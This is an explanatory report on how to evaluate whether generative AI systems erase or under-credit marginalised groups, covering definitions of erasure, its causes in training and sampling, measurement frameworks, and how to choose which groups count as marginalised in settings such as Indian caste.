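# Evaluating whether generative AI erases or under-credits the work of marginalised populations

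## What erasure and missing credit mean in generative AI

Generative AI systems train on very large collections of human work and produce text, images, music and other media. Researchers who study the social effects of these systems use *erasure* for outputs that play down or leave out people, their work or their ways of knowing, in a way that repeats an existing injustice. *Under-crediting* occurs when a system uses or describes someone's work but names that person less often, or less accurately, than comparable contributors. Both terms refer here to the treatment of marginalised groups, meaning groups with less power or recognition than others in a stated place, field and time.

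The failures differ widely in practice. One is omission, where a group or its work does not appear at all, and travel advice gives a plain example. In *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models*, Qadri, Davani and colleagues (2025) collected 280 answers to prompts of the form "I like art. Which city should I visit?", swapping in other interests such as museums and spirituality. No answer named a city in West, East or Central Africa, Central Asia, the Caribbean, Polynesia, Melanesia or Micronesia. Southern Europe came up in 49% of answers and Northern Europe in 28%, where the city was always London.

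In simplification, the group appears, but only as a one-dimensional picture. Vassel, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychosocial Impacts of Generative AI Harms*, studied 150,000 very short stories about American classrooms, written by models of the ChatGPT-4 and Claude 2 generation. Forty-seven of the stories discussed Native Americans, and over three-quarters of those presented them as a historical topic for somebody else to study. One of the rare Native American students, Ben, "defied stereotypes" by being good at economics. The percentage rests on only 47 stories, but that count, about one story in 3,200, also shows how rarely the models discussed Native Americans.

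Music gives a case of use without credit. In June 2026 Alex Reisner, a reporter at *The Atlantic*, made it possible to search, by artist, four datasets of songs that circulate among AI developers. APRA AMCOS, in *Songs from Midnight Oil, Cold Chisel, Sia & more stolen* (2026), listed Yothu Yindi, Gurrumul and William Barton among the Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander artists in them, and Maisey Rika and Horomona Horo among the Māori ones. APRA AMCOS licenses music for Australian and New Zealand songwriters, so it has a stake in the argument. A song's presence in a dataset also does not prove that a company trained on it, as *The Atlantic* cautioned and Michael West Media repeated in *Aussie music stars sing out against big AI song scrape*. The datasets also include Kylie Minogue and AC/DC, so inclusion without credit does not by itself establish that Indigenous musicians fared worse than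 others. Their case differs because cultural protocols as well as copyright govern many of their recordings, as Leah Flanagan of APRA AMCOS pointed out. Australian law does not recognise Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property as a legal right, according to EconoTimes in *Australian Artist Warns AI Could Undermine First Nations Artists' Control* (2026).

Generative AI can also credit work to the wrong person. In *AI like ChatGPT and Bard are erasing women*, the writer Susie Alegre recounts asking ChatGPT in early 2023 who wrote her book *Freedom to Think*. It gave a fairly accurate synopsis but named an Australian biologist as the author. Further attempts brought the total to twenty names, none of them hers. ChatGPT then produced a paragraph "in the style of Susie Alegre" when asked. This is one person's session with an old model, and the book came out after the model's training data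 ended, so the synopsis may have been a good guess from the title. The wrong names were guesses too, but they are still of interest because only one of the twenty was a woman's.

Researchers do not use these words consistently. Engelmann and Susser (2026), in *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, treat erasure as one kind of omission, in which a system gives a group the symbols of a dominant group until the first group is no longer distinct. Other researchers use erasure to mean simply absence. In this report, erasure is the broader term and covers both omission and simplification. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, offer a six-part definition meant to reduce this confusion.

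### Where work and names get lost

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. During training, software has the model predict the next word or piece of a word in a passage of collected text, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual continuation more probable. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Image generators learn in a similar way from pictures paired with captions.

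Loss can begin when developers collect training data. Work that nobody has put online, or that exists mainly in speech and performance, never enters the collection. Work can also be collected without its creator's name, as when a program that gathers web pages copies a photograph but not the photographer's byline. Developers then filter the collection to remove duplicates, spam and offensive material, and a crude filter can discard a community's own writing along with the abuse aimed at it.

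Training loses information in two ways. It adjusts the model more for frequent patterns than for rare ones, so the model learns the rare ones weakly. *The Algorithmic Unconscious*, a 2026 paper, emphasises this point, arguing that minority forms fade without anybody intending it. It gives the example of a speaker of Darija, the everyday Arabic of Morocco, whose language comes back as Modern Standard Arabic. The argument is theoretical, and the paper does not measure how often this happens. Training also leaves no record in the model's parameters of which document contributed what, so a style or an idea can survive without its connection to an author.

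The next step is sampling, in which software draws each word from the probabilities the model assigns to all the candidates. A setting called temperature, written *T*, controls the draw. The software raises every probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they sum to one. As a simplified example, suppose an answer comes down to a choice between two inventors with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. At *T* = 1, the less favoured inventor appears in 20% of answers. At *T* = 0.7, an ordinary setting, the probabilities become 0.727 and 0.100, which rescale to 88% and 12%. As *T* approaches zero, the second inventor's share falls to zero. Someone who asks five times at *T* = 0.7 has a slightly better than even chance (0.88⁵ ≈ 0.53) of never seeing the second name, even though the model still assigns it a probability of 0.2.

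Real models show something similar. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models about 21 disputed inventions in twelve languages, repeating each question five times at a temperature of 0.7. For insulin, where Frederick Banting is the dominant name and Nicolae Paulescu the lower-status rival, 23.6% of answers presented a single discoverer as settled fact. Across all the disputes, open questions produced single-name answers 11.2% of the time, compared with 3.1% when the question named two candidates.

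In the radio results, almost every answer (99.2%) acknowledged more than one claimant or an open dispute. Yet the Russian claimant, Alexander Popov, appeared in 85% of answers to questions in Russian and only 48% in the other languages. An evaluator who checked only whether answers acknowledged a dispute would have given these models a nearly perfect score, even though about half of the non-Russian answers omitted Popov. The models usually named him in Russian, so the omissions can't be explained by his absence from the training data. Guey and colleagues think questions in each language may elicit the associations found in training text in that language, but they did not have the training data to check.

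Many chatbots now also use retrieval, which means they search the web and add the pages they find to the model's input while it answers. The search may miss a work. The answer may also use a page without naming it, or cite a news site that repeated a finding and omit the people who made it.

So a missing name can have at least five causes, and evaluators usually can't tell them apart by looking at outputs. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) lists cultural and linguistic erasure as an open problem and calls for both better benchmarks and causal studies that connect particular training choices to particular losses.

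### Older ideas about the same problem

Long before generative AI, media scholars worried about groups that newspapers, film and television either ignored or reduced to caricature. The sociologist Gaye Tuchman called the result "symbolic annihilation". Qadri and colleagues take their two kinds of erasure from this tradition. Its main contribution is the idea that a group can appear in the media and still be erased if it is shown only as a caricature.

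In their other experiment, a model wrote 50 descriptions of each of 50 cities, so a count of mentions would have found no difference between the cities. Crowdworkers then marked the themes in each description. Eight of the ten cities that scored highest on culture were Western, and nine of the ten that scored lowest were in Africa or Asia. African cities were more likely than cities on any other continent to get a description about the economy.

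Engelmann and Susser argue that accuracy is the wrong test for a depiction, or at least an incomplete one. Many groups have no stable, agreed description to check against, it is unclear who has the authority to settle disagreements within a group, and an accurate depiction, such as one based on economic facts about Lagos, can still help keep a harmful hierarchy in place. Following the philosopher Nancy Fraser, they would ask whether a depiction makes it harder for people to take part in society as equals. That seems right as an account of the harm, but it is much harder to score than accuracy.

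Credit has been studied separately, in research on science. In 1968 Robert Merton described the *Matthew effect*, in which already famous scientists get more recognition than others for the same achievement. In 1993 the historian Margaret Rossiter named the *Matilda effect*, the tendency to overlook women's contributions or credit them to men. *Know Their Name* (2024) traces the name to Matilda Joslyn Gage, a suffragist who complained that even the United States census failed to count women among the country's inventors.

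The Matthew effect can make a model look biased against women even without any prejudice, because the model produces famous names more often when they appear more often in its training data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model names 60% of highly cited scientists and 10% of the rest, whatever their gender. If 40% of the men and 20% of the women in a field are highly cited, the model names 30% of the men and 20% of the women. The ten-point gap comes entirely from fame. It would disappear if an evaluator compared men and women with equal citations, and the evaluator might then report no bias. But if the women have fewer citations because colleagues credited their work to men, controlling for citations hides the Matilda effect. Both comparisons are worth making, because the first measures the overall gap and the second measures whether the model names equally cited men and women at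 different rates.

Raw shares are even weaker evidence. *Know Their Name* cites a study in which men received 77.9% of 1,642 awards in blood and cancer medicine. Judging whether the awards were skewed would also require knowing the share of men among the people who could have won.

Merton also noticed that several people often make the same discovery independently, which limits when an evaluator can say that a model credited the wrong person. *Freedom to Think* has one author, so naming anyone else is an error. But several people have defensible claims to have invented the radio, so an evaluator can ask who an answer leaves out but can't mark it against a single correct name.

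The third tradition is philosophical. In 2007 Miranda Fricker introduced *epistemic injustice*, meaning wrongs done to people as knowers. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) explains its two forms and extends them to generative AI. *Testimonial injustice* happens when prejudice leads listeners to give a speaker less credibility than the speaker deserves. The paper's example is the residents of Flint, Michigan, whose complaints about foul tap water officials kept dismissing. *Hermeneutical injustice* happens when a society lacks the shared concepts to make sense of some people's experience, as transgender people have often found. A generative model can repeat prejudiced accounts from its training data at huge scale and with an air of objectivity, and it can lack the concepts needed to describe a group's experience on the group's own terms.

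The "ways of knowing" part of the definition of erasure comes from Fricker's theory of epistemic injustice. A model could name the right number of Indigenous authors and still explain all their work in somebody else's categories, which a count of names would not detect. Critics say that Fricker herself did not fully acknowledge Black feminist scholars who had explored similar ideas before her.

### How it became something to evaluate

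Language technology researchers were already writing about erasure in 2021, when one group applied the word to the treatment of nonbinary gender identities. Solaiman, Talat and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society*, included erasure in a general list of things to evaluate, which they built through workshops with experts from industry, universities, civil society and government. The latest version of that preprint carries a withdrawal notice. The version to cite now is Solaiman, Talat and colleagues (2025), *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems*, a chapter in an Oxford University Press handbook from December 2025.

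The framework by Solaiman and colleagues separates what an evaluator can test in the system alone, such as stereotypes or privacy, from effects that depend on people and society. The 2024 full text of the preprint lists "community erasure" among the social effects, under inequality, marginalization and violence. The entry covers less than its title suggests, dealing mostly with safety measures that backfire, such as content moderation that suppresses slurs a community has reclaimed. Solaiman and colleagues suggest testing whether a system works worse for some groups once those measures are in place.

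In half a sentence under a neighbouring heading, Solaiman and colleagues ask evaluators to consider whether work by or about marginalised people is harder to find or goes uncredited. They cite a study of undeclared work in Bosnia and Herzegovina, which is about informal employment, not authorship. Their framework therefore includes missing credit but not a way to measure it. In the same part of the text, they also warn that including people's work without their consent can harm them, which fits the Indigenous recordings better than "erasure" does.

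### Erasure, stereotyping and poorer service

Stereotyping and poorer service are easy to confuse with erasure. Stereotyping attaches a supposed trait to a group, while poorer service means that the system works less well for some of its users. Solaiman and colleagues list the two separately. In the classroom stories that Vassel and colleagues examined, students called Maria are stereotyped rather than absent. They appear in 13,346 stories, and in about 93% of those they are struggling and need help. This example also overlaps with simplification, because the stories rarely portray Maria any other way.

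All three harms appear together in how models respond to dialect. In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 text by native speakers of ten varieties of English and had native speakers judge the replies. The models defaulted to "standard" English, which erased the other varieties from the replies. Replies to speakers of those varieties were rated 19% worse for stereotyping and 9% worse for comprehension, the latter being a form of poorer service. GPT-4's replies showed better comprehension than GPT-3.5's but 18% more stereotyping, so progress on one harm is weak evidence of progress on the others.

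Both models are long out of date, but newer work has similar findings. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) reports statistically significant differences between dialects in chatbot results on everyday shopping questions. *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (2026) comes close to separating erasure from poor service. Across 22,350 outputs based on texts in different varieties of English, models removed 10.26% of the cultural markers on average, often while keeping the meaning intact. They removed honorifics and other politeness markers at 1.9 times the rate of ordinary vocabulary. A prompt asking the model to preserve the markers reduced the loss by 29% without any loss of meaning, so at least part of it was avoidable. A lost marker does not necessarily count as erasure, since a writer who wanted plain business English may have wanted the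 honorifics removed.

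## Stating what would count as erasure in a given test

Erasure is a *construct*, which means that nobody can observe it directly. An evaluator has to infer it from things they can observe, such as a name or an honorific missing from an output. Democracy and intelligence are also constructs, and social scientists have long tried to measure them.

### From a broad idea to a number

The political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier divided this kind of measurement into four levels in *Measurement Validity* (2001). Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) adapted the scheme to AI in *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*. The first level is the *background concept*, everything that people might mean by a word such as "erasure". Evaluators narrow this to a *systematised concept*, an explicit definition that connects the idea to something observable.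 They then build *measurement instruments*, such as test questions, instructions for annotators and scoring rules, and apply them to a model's outputs to produce the *measurements*.

Wallach and colleagues illustrate the steps with text that demeans social groups. The evaluator picks the groups, say women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and then looks in fields such as sociolinguistics for observable signs, like sentences that equate a group with an animal or a disease. Each sign becomes an *indicator*, here a count of how often it occurs in an output. Adding up the counts gives a score for that output, and adding up the scores gives a total for a set of outputs. The evaluator defines all of this before deciding whether sociolinguists, members of the groups or crowdworkers will do the counting.

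This method works less well for erasure. An annotator can count the insults in a text, but needs some idea of what the text should have included to count omissions.

The definition of erasure can change a test's result more than the choice of model does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evaluator checks 100 AI summaries of meetings. Forty leave out someone who spoke. In 15 of those 40, the missing person had made a proposal that the meeting adopted, and in nine of those 15, that person also belonged to a group whose ideas the organisation tends to credit to others. The erasure rate is 40%, 15% or 9%, depending on which of these omissions the definition counts.

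Adcock and Collier wanted researchers to keep disputes about a concept apart from disputes about its measurement. A developer who objects to the 9% may think annotators overlooked names that the summaries had misspelled, which better annotation would settle. But better annotation won't help if the developer thinks a summary should record decisions and has no need to name anyone. Wallach and colleagues add that writing the definition down separately has a practical benefit, because people who would never read a scoring script, such as members of the affected groups, can then argue about it.

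Machine learning researchers often skip this step. Wallach and colleagues point out that two widely used tests for stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, give only a general definition of a stereotype. The crowdworkers who helped build them had to decide for themselves whether, for instance, a true generalisation about a group counted as a stereotype.

Tests of other abilities have the same weakness. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 tests of language models from leading conferences and found that 78.2% defined what they were measuring. Of those definitions, 47.8% were contested, so only about 41% of the tests had a widely accepted definition (0.782 × 0.522). These figures are approximate because reviewers who read the same papers agreed only moderately on how to classify them. For contested ideas, Bean and colleagues suggest also stating what the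 idea excludes. An evaluator of erasure could start by stating that a summary can't erase what the original never mentioned.

### The six parts of a definition

Liu and colleagues list what to specify when defining erasure. They drew the list from earlier writing on erasure, inside and outside AI, and checked it against actual outputs. They define erasure as the *de-emphasis* of a *target* in an *object of analysis*, which ought to reflect some *base knowledge*. The evaluator judges erasure against an *alternative* that does less to reproduce a set of *background conditions*.

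In their main example, a system summarising a news article about a police shooting produces the sentence "He then died in an officer-involved shooting."

The target is whatever the evaluator suspects the system of erasing, which in this example is the role of the police in the man's death. A target can be a person or group, but also a language, a history or a point of view. The people harmed by the erasure may not be the target. For example, when a history leaves out the colonial states responsible for the events it describes, those states are the target, but the omission harms Indigenous communities by shifting responsibility onto them.

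The object of analysis is what the evaluator inspects, which in this test is the summary. In other tests it might be a ranked list, a label on a photograph or the selection of training data.

Base knowledge is the information that the object ought to reflect, which for a summary is the article. If the article never established who fired, a summary that leaves the question open erases nothing, though the article itself might need examining. For a chatbot, base knowledge is much harder to define. Liu and colleagues argue that it depends on what people expect of the system as well as on its training data. A general-purpose system trained only on English text could therefore be at fault for poor answers about non-Western traditions. That seems right, because otherwise a developer could excuse any gap in the answers by pointing to the same gap in the data.

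Background conditions are existing patterns, usually unjust ones, that an output should not repeat. In this example, they come from research on the news media, in which critics say that news outlets habitually play down the police's use of deadly force.

The alternative, "police officers shot and killed him", counts as better because it reflects the same article and repeats the habit less. The system does not have to be able to produce the alternative. For example, if software can only label people as men or women, an evaluator can still compare its output with a wider set of labels.

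De-emphasis is the difference between the two versions that makes the target less noticeable. The summary uses "died", which doesn't require naming a killer, and refers to the shooting with a noun phrase that leaves the officer's part in it vague. De-emphasis can take many other forms. After the Olympic diver Tom Daley announced that he was in a relationship with a man and added that he still fancied girls, most British newspapers that covered the story called him gay, a false label that hid his attraction to women. Labels can also be accurate but too general. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of software that tags a picture of suffragists marching as "people", "walking" and "street", which omits why the women were there.

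Whether an error in a summary counts as erasure can depend on background conditions. One article covered an alleged hate crime in a Florida bar, where a white man had reportedly told another customer that the bar was not for Black people and then hit him with a bottle. A summary of the article described the victim as white. Liu and colleagues argue that this error can count as erasure because American media already under-report and misreport racist attacks.

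The other article was about men in Edinburgh who posed as police officers to steal from tourists. It gave the nationalities of several victims and described the thieves as southern European, and the summary left all of this out. The summary clearly de-emphasised these details, but Liu and colleagues reached no verdict. They could not identify an injustice that the summary repeated, and they were not sure that a version with the nationalities would be better. Some readers might object to "southern European". Their restraint is sensible, but it makes the verdict depend on how much the evaluator knows. Failing to find an unjust pattern is weak evidence that none exists, especially when the evaluator doesn't know the place well.

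### A missing name in a meeting summary

Liu and colleagues also mention a meeting summary that omits one employee's contribution, but they do not develop the example. It directly concerns credit, so an invented case can supply the missing details.

A hospital team meets because blood samples keep arriving late at the laboratory. Rosa, a porter, points out that the last van leaves before the afternoon clinic closes and proposes moving it to five o'clock. The team agrees, and Daniel, a manager, offers to tell the drivers. An AI system then writes: "The team will move the last van to five o'clock. Daniel will inform the drivers." The hospital's past minutes usually named managers who made suggestions but not porters who did.

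With the six parts filled in as follows, the summary erases Rosa's contribution. Changing any one of them changes the verdict or the reason for it.

| Part | In this case | A possible change | Verdict after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Rosa's authorship of the proposal | The proposal itself | No erasure, since the summary reports the proposal |
| Object of analysis | The summary | The summary and a list of who proposed what, which staff receive together | Probably no erasure, if staff read both |
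| Background conditions | Past minutes usually name managers but not porters | Past minutes name both equally often | A poor summary, but no grounds yet for calling it erasure |
| Base knowledge | A transcript with the speakers' names | A transcript without names | No erasure by the summariser, unless users expect it to recognise voices |
| Alternative | "The team adopted Rosa's proposal to move the last van" | A summary that names nobody | Still a fault, but the fault is that only Daniel gets a mention |
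| De-emphasis | The summary leaves out Rosa's name | The summary names Rosa, but only in its last line | Depends on whether readers are likely to miss it |

Changing the alternative has the least obvious consequences. A summary that names nobody treats porters and managers alike, so it repeats the old habit less than the actual summary does and qualifies as an alternative. However, an evaluator who adopts it is in effect telling the developer to delete Daniel's name, while one who keeps the original alternative is telling the developer to add Rosa's. Either repair would close the gap between porters and managers, but only adding Rosa's name gives her any credit. An evaluator who cares about credit therefore has to write the alternative down, because a score for the gap alone would improve with either repair.

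A summary that leaves Rosa out repeats the old habit just as much when it follows a hospital rule to name only people who have tasks to do, so it can't serve as the better alternative. If the hospital defends the omission by citing that rule, the fault lies with the rule instead of the software.

Researchers also disagree about whether Rosa alone can be the target. Liu and colleagues would count her as a target even if her job played no part, provided that her coworkers had routinely overlooked her in the past. Katzman and colleagues hold that representational harms, which include erasure and stereotyping, concern the standing of whole groups and not specific individuals. In either case, a test of whether AI under-credits marginalised people needs evidence about a group, here porters, and a justification for choosing that group.

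### What earlier definitions left out

Liu and colleagues used the six parts to examine nine papers on erasure in language technology, which they found by searching for the word and its variants up to May 2025. Most of the papers agree that erasure reinforces some existing injustice, but several refer only to "existing power structures" or "harmful social hierarchies" without saying who has power over whom. This vagueness also affects the metrics. One study of geographical erasure compares the probability a model gives to each country's name with that country's share of the world's English speakers, but it is unclear why the two should match.

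The papers rarely state a better alternative. For at least seven of the nine, Liu and colleagues had to infer it from the paper's definition or measurements. In one of the remaining papers, Warmhold Mollema observes that when people ask ChatGPT what gives life to the body, Western biology, Christianity and popular culture dominate the answers, and concepts from Akan thought in West Africa never appear. Mollema does not want the Akan answer as the default either. This makes a good answer hard to specify, but without some attempt, nobody can tell whether a new model has improved.

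This review was small, and it judged papers by a scheme that is newer than the papers. Searching for the word "erasure" also misses studies that use other names for the same harm. Still, none of the nine papers focuses on who authored a work, so anyone testing for missing credit has to write most of the definition themselves.

### A definition based on speech acts

*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) offers a finished definition instead of a list of parts to fill in. It starts from the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea that people do things by speaking. Someone who says "Can you pass the salt?" utters a string of words, makes a request, and may get somebody to pass the salt. The paper treats a model's output in the same way, without supposing that the model intends anything. The system's behaviour is what the sentence does,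 as a reader would understand it. The harm is the effect of further entrenching a hierarchy in which some groups have more power, status or resources than others.

On this definition, an output counts as erasure if it disempowers a group by making a social hierarchy look simpler than it is, or the people in it more alike than they are. For example, the sentence "There is no way that bisexuality is a real thing" removes a group from the range of possible sexualities. The paper lists a dozen such patterns, including treating two groups as the same, denying that a group exists, playing down its suffering and arguing that it should get no special treatment.

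This makes annotation easier, because an annotator can match a sentence to a pattern without imagining a better output or rating how bad the sentence is. Corvi and colleagues expect this to reduce disagreement between annotators, which is a plausible prediction rather than an experimental result. Separating behaviour from effect also helps, because an evaluator can find a denial by reading outputs but would have to study people to find out whether they then take less part in public life.

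The definition by Corvi and colleagues is poorly suited to omissions. Under it, an output can entrench a hierarchy only if it first brings that hierarchy to the reader's attention by mentioning it or one of its groups, explicitly or implicitly. The summary about the vans mentions neither Rosa nor porters, so an annotator would have nothing to mark. Reading "implicitly" broadly enough to cover the summary would make almost any text that leaves somebody out qualify. The definition by Liu and colleagues works better here because the alternative includes the missing name.

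Refusals make the difference clearer. Liu and colleagues, applying their six parts to the speech-act definition, suggested that an empty answer could be better than a sentence denying that a group exists. That is reasonable for a test of denials, but in a test of credit, a model that gave an empty answer to every question about women inventors would commit no erasing act and get a perfect score.

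Corvi and colleagues also distinguish hierarchies that run through society, such as race, gender and socioeconomic status, from local ones within a family or an organisation, and they classify harms that follow a local hierarchy as harms to individuals. They give the example "Sally is terrible at math", which they do not call stereotyping because nothing in the sentence connects Sally's ability with being a woman, or even establishes that Sally is human. Rosa's case could fit either category, since she is one employee in one hospital but porters also have a lower socioeconomic status than managers. The caution about Sally applies to credit too, because one woman's missing name does not show that her gender had anything to do with the omission.

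Papers also label similar harms differently. Corvi and colleagues classify praise that reduces a group to a single trait, such as bravery in the face of adversity, as demeaning, while Qadri and colleagues count one-dimensional portrayals of a culture as erasure. Two evaluators could therefore find the same problems in the same outputs but report different amounts of erasure.

An evaluator can use both approaches by first filling in the six parts, then checking outputs that mention the group against the speech-act patterns to see whether they de-emphasise it.

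### One output or a pattern over many

Corvi and colleagues look for individual acts of erasure and leave differences across many outputs to future work. Earlier studies of erasure often look for those differences instead. Katzman and colleagues describe both approaches for software that tags images. If the available tags include "Bible" but not "Quran" or "Torah", the problem is visible in the list of tags. If the software gives dishes from the Global North their specific names but tags those from the Global South as "food", the problem is visible only across many photographs, because "food" is a correct tag for each one. They conclude that no single approach is definitive.

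Liu and colleagues encourage researchers to look for cases where a single output is enough to show erasure, and one of their examples concerns recognition. In September 2024 they came across two outputs on social media, from Claude and ChatGPT, that answered a request to list three female researchers in deep learning. Both lists included Yoshua Bengio, who is a man. The target is women in the field, because his name took the place of a woman's. The alternative is any list of three prominent women in deep learning, and the background conditions are the under-representation of women in science and discrimination against them. Bengio's own gender is not a target, because Liu and colleagues found no unjust pattern that the mistake about him would repeat.

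The example works because the request itself determines what a correct answer must contain. A list of three women should contain three women, whatever the share of women in deep learning. However, the example is very weak evidence about the models, because the model versions, settings and date are unknown, and people tend to share outputs because they are strange. The two lists show that the error happened, but we can't use them to estimate how often it happens.

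An evaluator could find out by sending the request to a current model 100 times. If no man appears on any list, the true error rate is probably below 3%, because a model with a 3% rate would produce 100 lists without an error only about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). It would also make sense to ask for three male researchers. If women appear on those lists just as often, the model makes gender errors in general. The mistakes on the women's lists could still count as erasure under the definition by Liu and colleagues, since women start with less recognition, but the developer would be looking for a different cause.

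Some erasure is visible only as a pattern, because no single answer is wrong. Recommending southern Europe to an art lover is good advice, for example, but Qadri and colleagues found gaps in travel recommendations that show up only across many answers. Liu and colleagues suspect that researchers also turn to patterns for a less satisfactory reason: they have not yet decided what injustice they are looking for and hope to find it in the data.

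Rosa's case needs both kinds of evidence. Comparing one summary with its transcript is enough to show that her name is missing. Showing that the system under-credits porters requires a comparison with similar contributions by other people. Suppose the hospital's meetings adopted 12 proposals from porters and 20 from managers, and the summaries named the porter in three cases (25%) and the manager in 14 (70%). If those 17 credits had been spread at random across the 32 proposals, porters would have received three or fewer less than 2% of the time. The gap is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, although managers may have explained their proposals at greater length.

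Totals can also hide erasure. A system might name porters and managers equally often overall but leave out the porters whenever a proposal is important. The percentages would look fair, and an evaluator would have to read the individual summaries to notice.

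## Deciding who is marginalised in the setting being tested

Porters were a sensible group to test in Rosa's hospital because they had less power than managers and the minutes habitually left them out. An evaluator couldn't assume that either was true of another hospital. A group can have little power in one place, field or period and much more in another, so Liu and colleagues want evaluators to establish the relevant injustice for each setting they test.

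### Place, field and time

The status of Bengali speakers has changed with place and period. *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?* (2025) recounts that when printing came to Bengal, the Ghoti dialect of upper-caste Hindu landlords in the west became the standard. The eastern Bangal dialect, which people associated with farming and refugees, lost status. Partition in 1947 put West Bengal in Hindu-majority India and East Bengal in Pakistan. Pakistani rule marginalised Muslims and lower-caste Hindus in East Bengal until it became independent as Bangladesh in 1971. Muslims are now the majority in Bangladesh and a minority in West Bengal, so anyone testing how a model treats "Bengali Muslims" has to state which side of the border they mean.

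A group's position also varies between fields, and even within one. Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023), in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, note that women make up 56% of the American Sociological Association, but 83% of its section on sex and gender and 33% of its section on mathematical sociology. An evaluator who relied on the overall figure would misjudge women's share of both sections.

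A group that is a majority worldwide can be a minority in a discipline. Most of the world's people live in Asia, but only about one in seven of the 19,924 social scientists who answered a survey by Lockhart and colleagues identified as Asian. The survey covered authors in sociology, economics and communication journals, so it doesn't measure how many social scientists publish elsewhere.

Language creates similar differences within one country. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that models do worse on each lower tier of Indian languages, and that the gap is widest when a task depends on cultural context rather than translation. *TALES* (2025), a study of AI-written stories about India, found more cultural misrepresentation in Indian languages with less digital text and for people from less well-known regions. Testing only in English or Hindi would miss many of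 these differences.

### Large groups without power

Caste is a hereditary hierarchy, traditionally tied to occupation, that still shapes life in much of South Asia. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (Seth, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) reports that 64% of people in India belong to groups that the government lists as disadvantaged. These are the Scheduled Castes, who include the Dalits that upper castes long treated as "untouchable"; the Scheduled Tribes; and the Other Backward Classes, a broad middle group. The paper's separate shares for the three groups add up to 69%, so the exact figure is uncertain, but on either figure most Indians belong to a group with less power than the minority above them.

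The contrast is sharper in science. Times Higher Education's *India struggles to fill academic posts set aside for lower castes* cites a *Nature* report that 98% of professors at the most selective Indian Institutes of Technology and the Indian Institute of Science come from privileged castes. Undark's *Dalit Scientists Face Barriers in India’s Top Science Institutes* (2021) reports that in 2020 the Indian Institutes of Technology in Mumbai and Delhi had no Dalit professors. They had 324 and 218 professors, respectively, in the General Category, which covers people outside the listed groups.

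An AI-generated list of professors at those two institutes that named no Dalits would therefore have matched the field exactly. This would show that the model had not made the exclusion worse, but not that Dalits have equal standing in Indian science. An evaluator who chose groups by looking for gaps between the output and the field would have missed Dalits.

Language models do not always treat small groups badly. *FairI Tales* (2025) tested how they judge people with different Indian identities and found a bias in favour of Buddhists, Jains and Sufis. Members of larger religions tended to do worse, and Dalits also did badly. These results show how models behave, not who holds power in society, but they are a good reason not to use a group's size to decide whether it is marginalised.

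Small numbers and lack of power sometimes go together. Women hold only 13.5% of science and engineering faculty posts at 98 Indian universities and institutes, ThePrint reported, and their share is even lower at the top-ranked ones. Before calling them marginalised in the field, an evaluator would still want evidence on hiring, promotion or credit for comparable work, because left-handed people could hold the same share of posts without being marginalised. That evidence is probably easy to find for these women.

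### Four ways to choose the categories

Legal categories are the easiest to use. Seth and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, write 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states. Half of the prompts asked for the caste of the main characters. The researchers looked up each caste in central and state government records and assigned it to one of four groups: General, Other Backward Classes, Scheduled Castes or Scheduled Tribes. Another team could repeat this classification, and the stories can be compared with population figures for each group.

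However, governments drew up these lists to allocate benefits such as reserved jobs. *The OBC conundrum in India's Census 2027* (Sharma, 2026) explains that India has no single national list of castes. The central list of Other Backward Classes is organised by state, and the states keep separate lists for their own purposes, so a community's category can depend on which list the evaluator uses. The four categories also cover more than 3,000 castes and subcastes. The General Category includes upper-caste Hindus but also some Muslims, who often face discrimination. When GPT-4 Turbo did write about tribal people in Odisha, the stories often called them simply "tribal" without naming a tribe. An evaluator using the legal categories would count such a story as representation, though it looks a lot like simplification.

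India's 2027 census may provide better figures because it will ask for everyone's caste. People outside the Scheduled Castes and Tribes will answer in their own words, so someone will have to sort millions of free-text answers into groups. Baudh (2026), in *Census 2027 will count caste*, argues that the data won't be usable and that the Other Backward Classes and General groups will remain unseen.

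Local scholarship can supply categories that the law lacks. Singh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Categories of Caste*, draw on Indian sociology to treat caste as a relation that people enforce in daily life, such as when a household employs a lower-caste helper but keeps her out of the kitchen. The team had a Gemini model draw people with 16 different names, alone and in every possible pair, in six everyday settings such as eating, studying and worship, which produced 1,536 images. The names included some that both upper and lower castes use, some without a surname, and some from Muslim and Christian communities, which also have castes.

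A test built only on the legal lists would have left out several of these people. But the choice of names rests partly on the researchers' own experience of growing up in India, so another team might choose or read them differently. Local scholarship can also have the same gaps as local universities. If an institute has no Dalit professors, an evaluator should be careful about relying on its faculty to describe caste.

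Self-identification, in which people state their own identity, is the best evidence of how they see themselves. *Origin, gender and academic age diversity indicators for UK research communities* accepts this but doesn't use the method because it isn't feasible at the scale of its dataset. Surveys also miss inventors who have died and any who decline to answer, some of whom have good reasons, such as keeping their caste or sexuality private at work.

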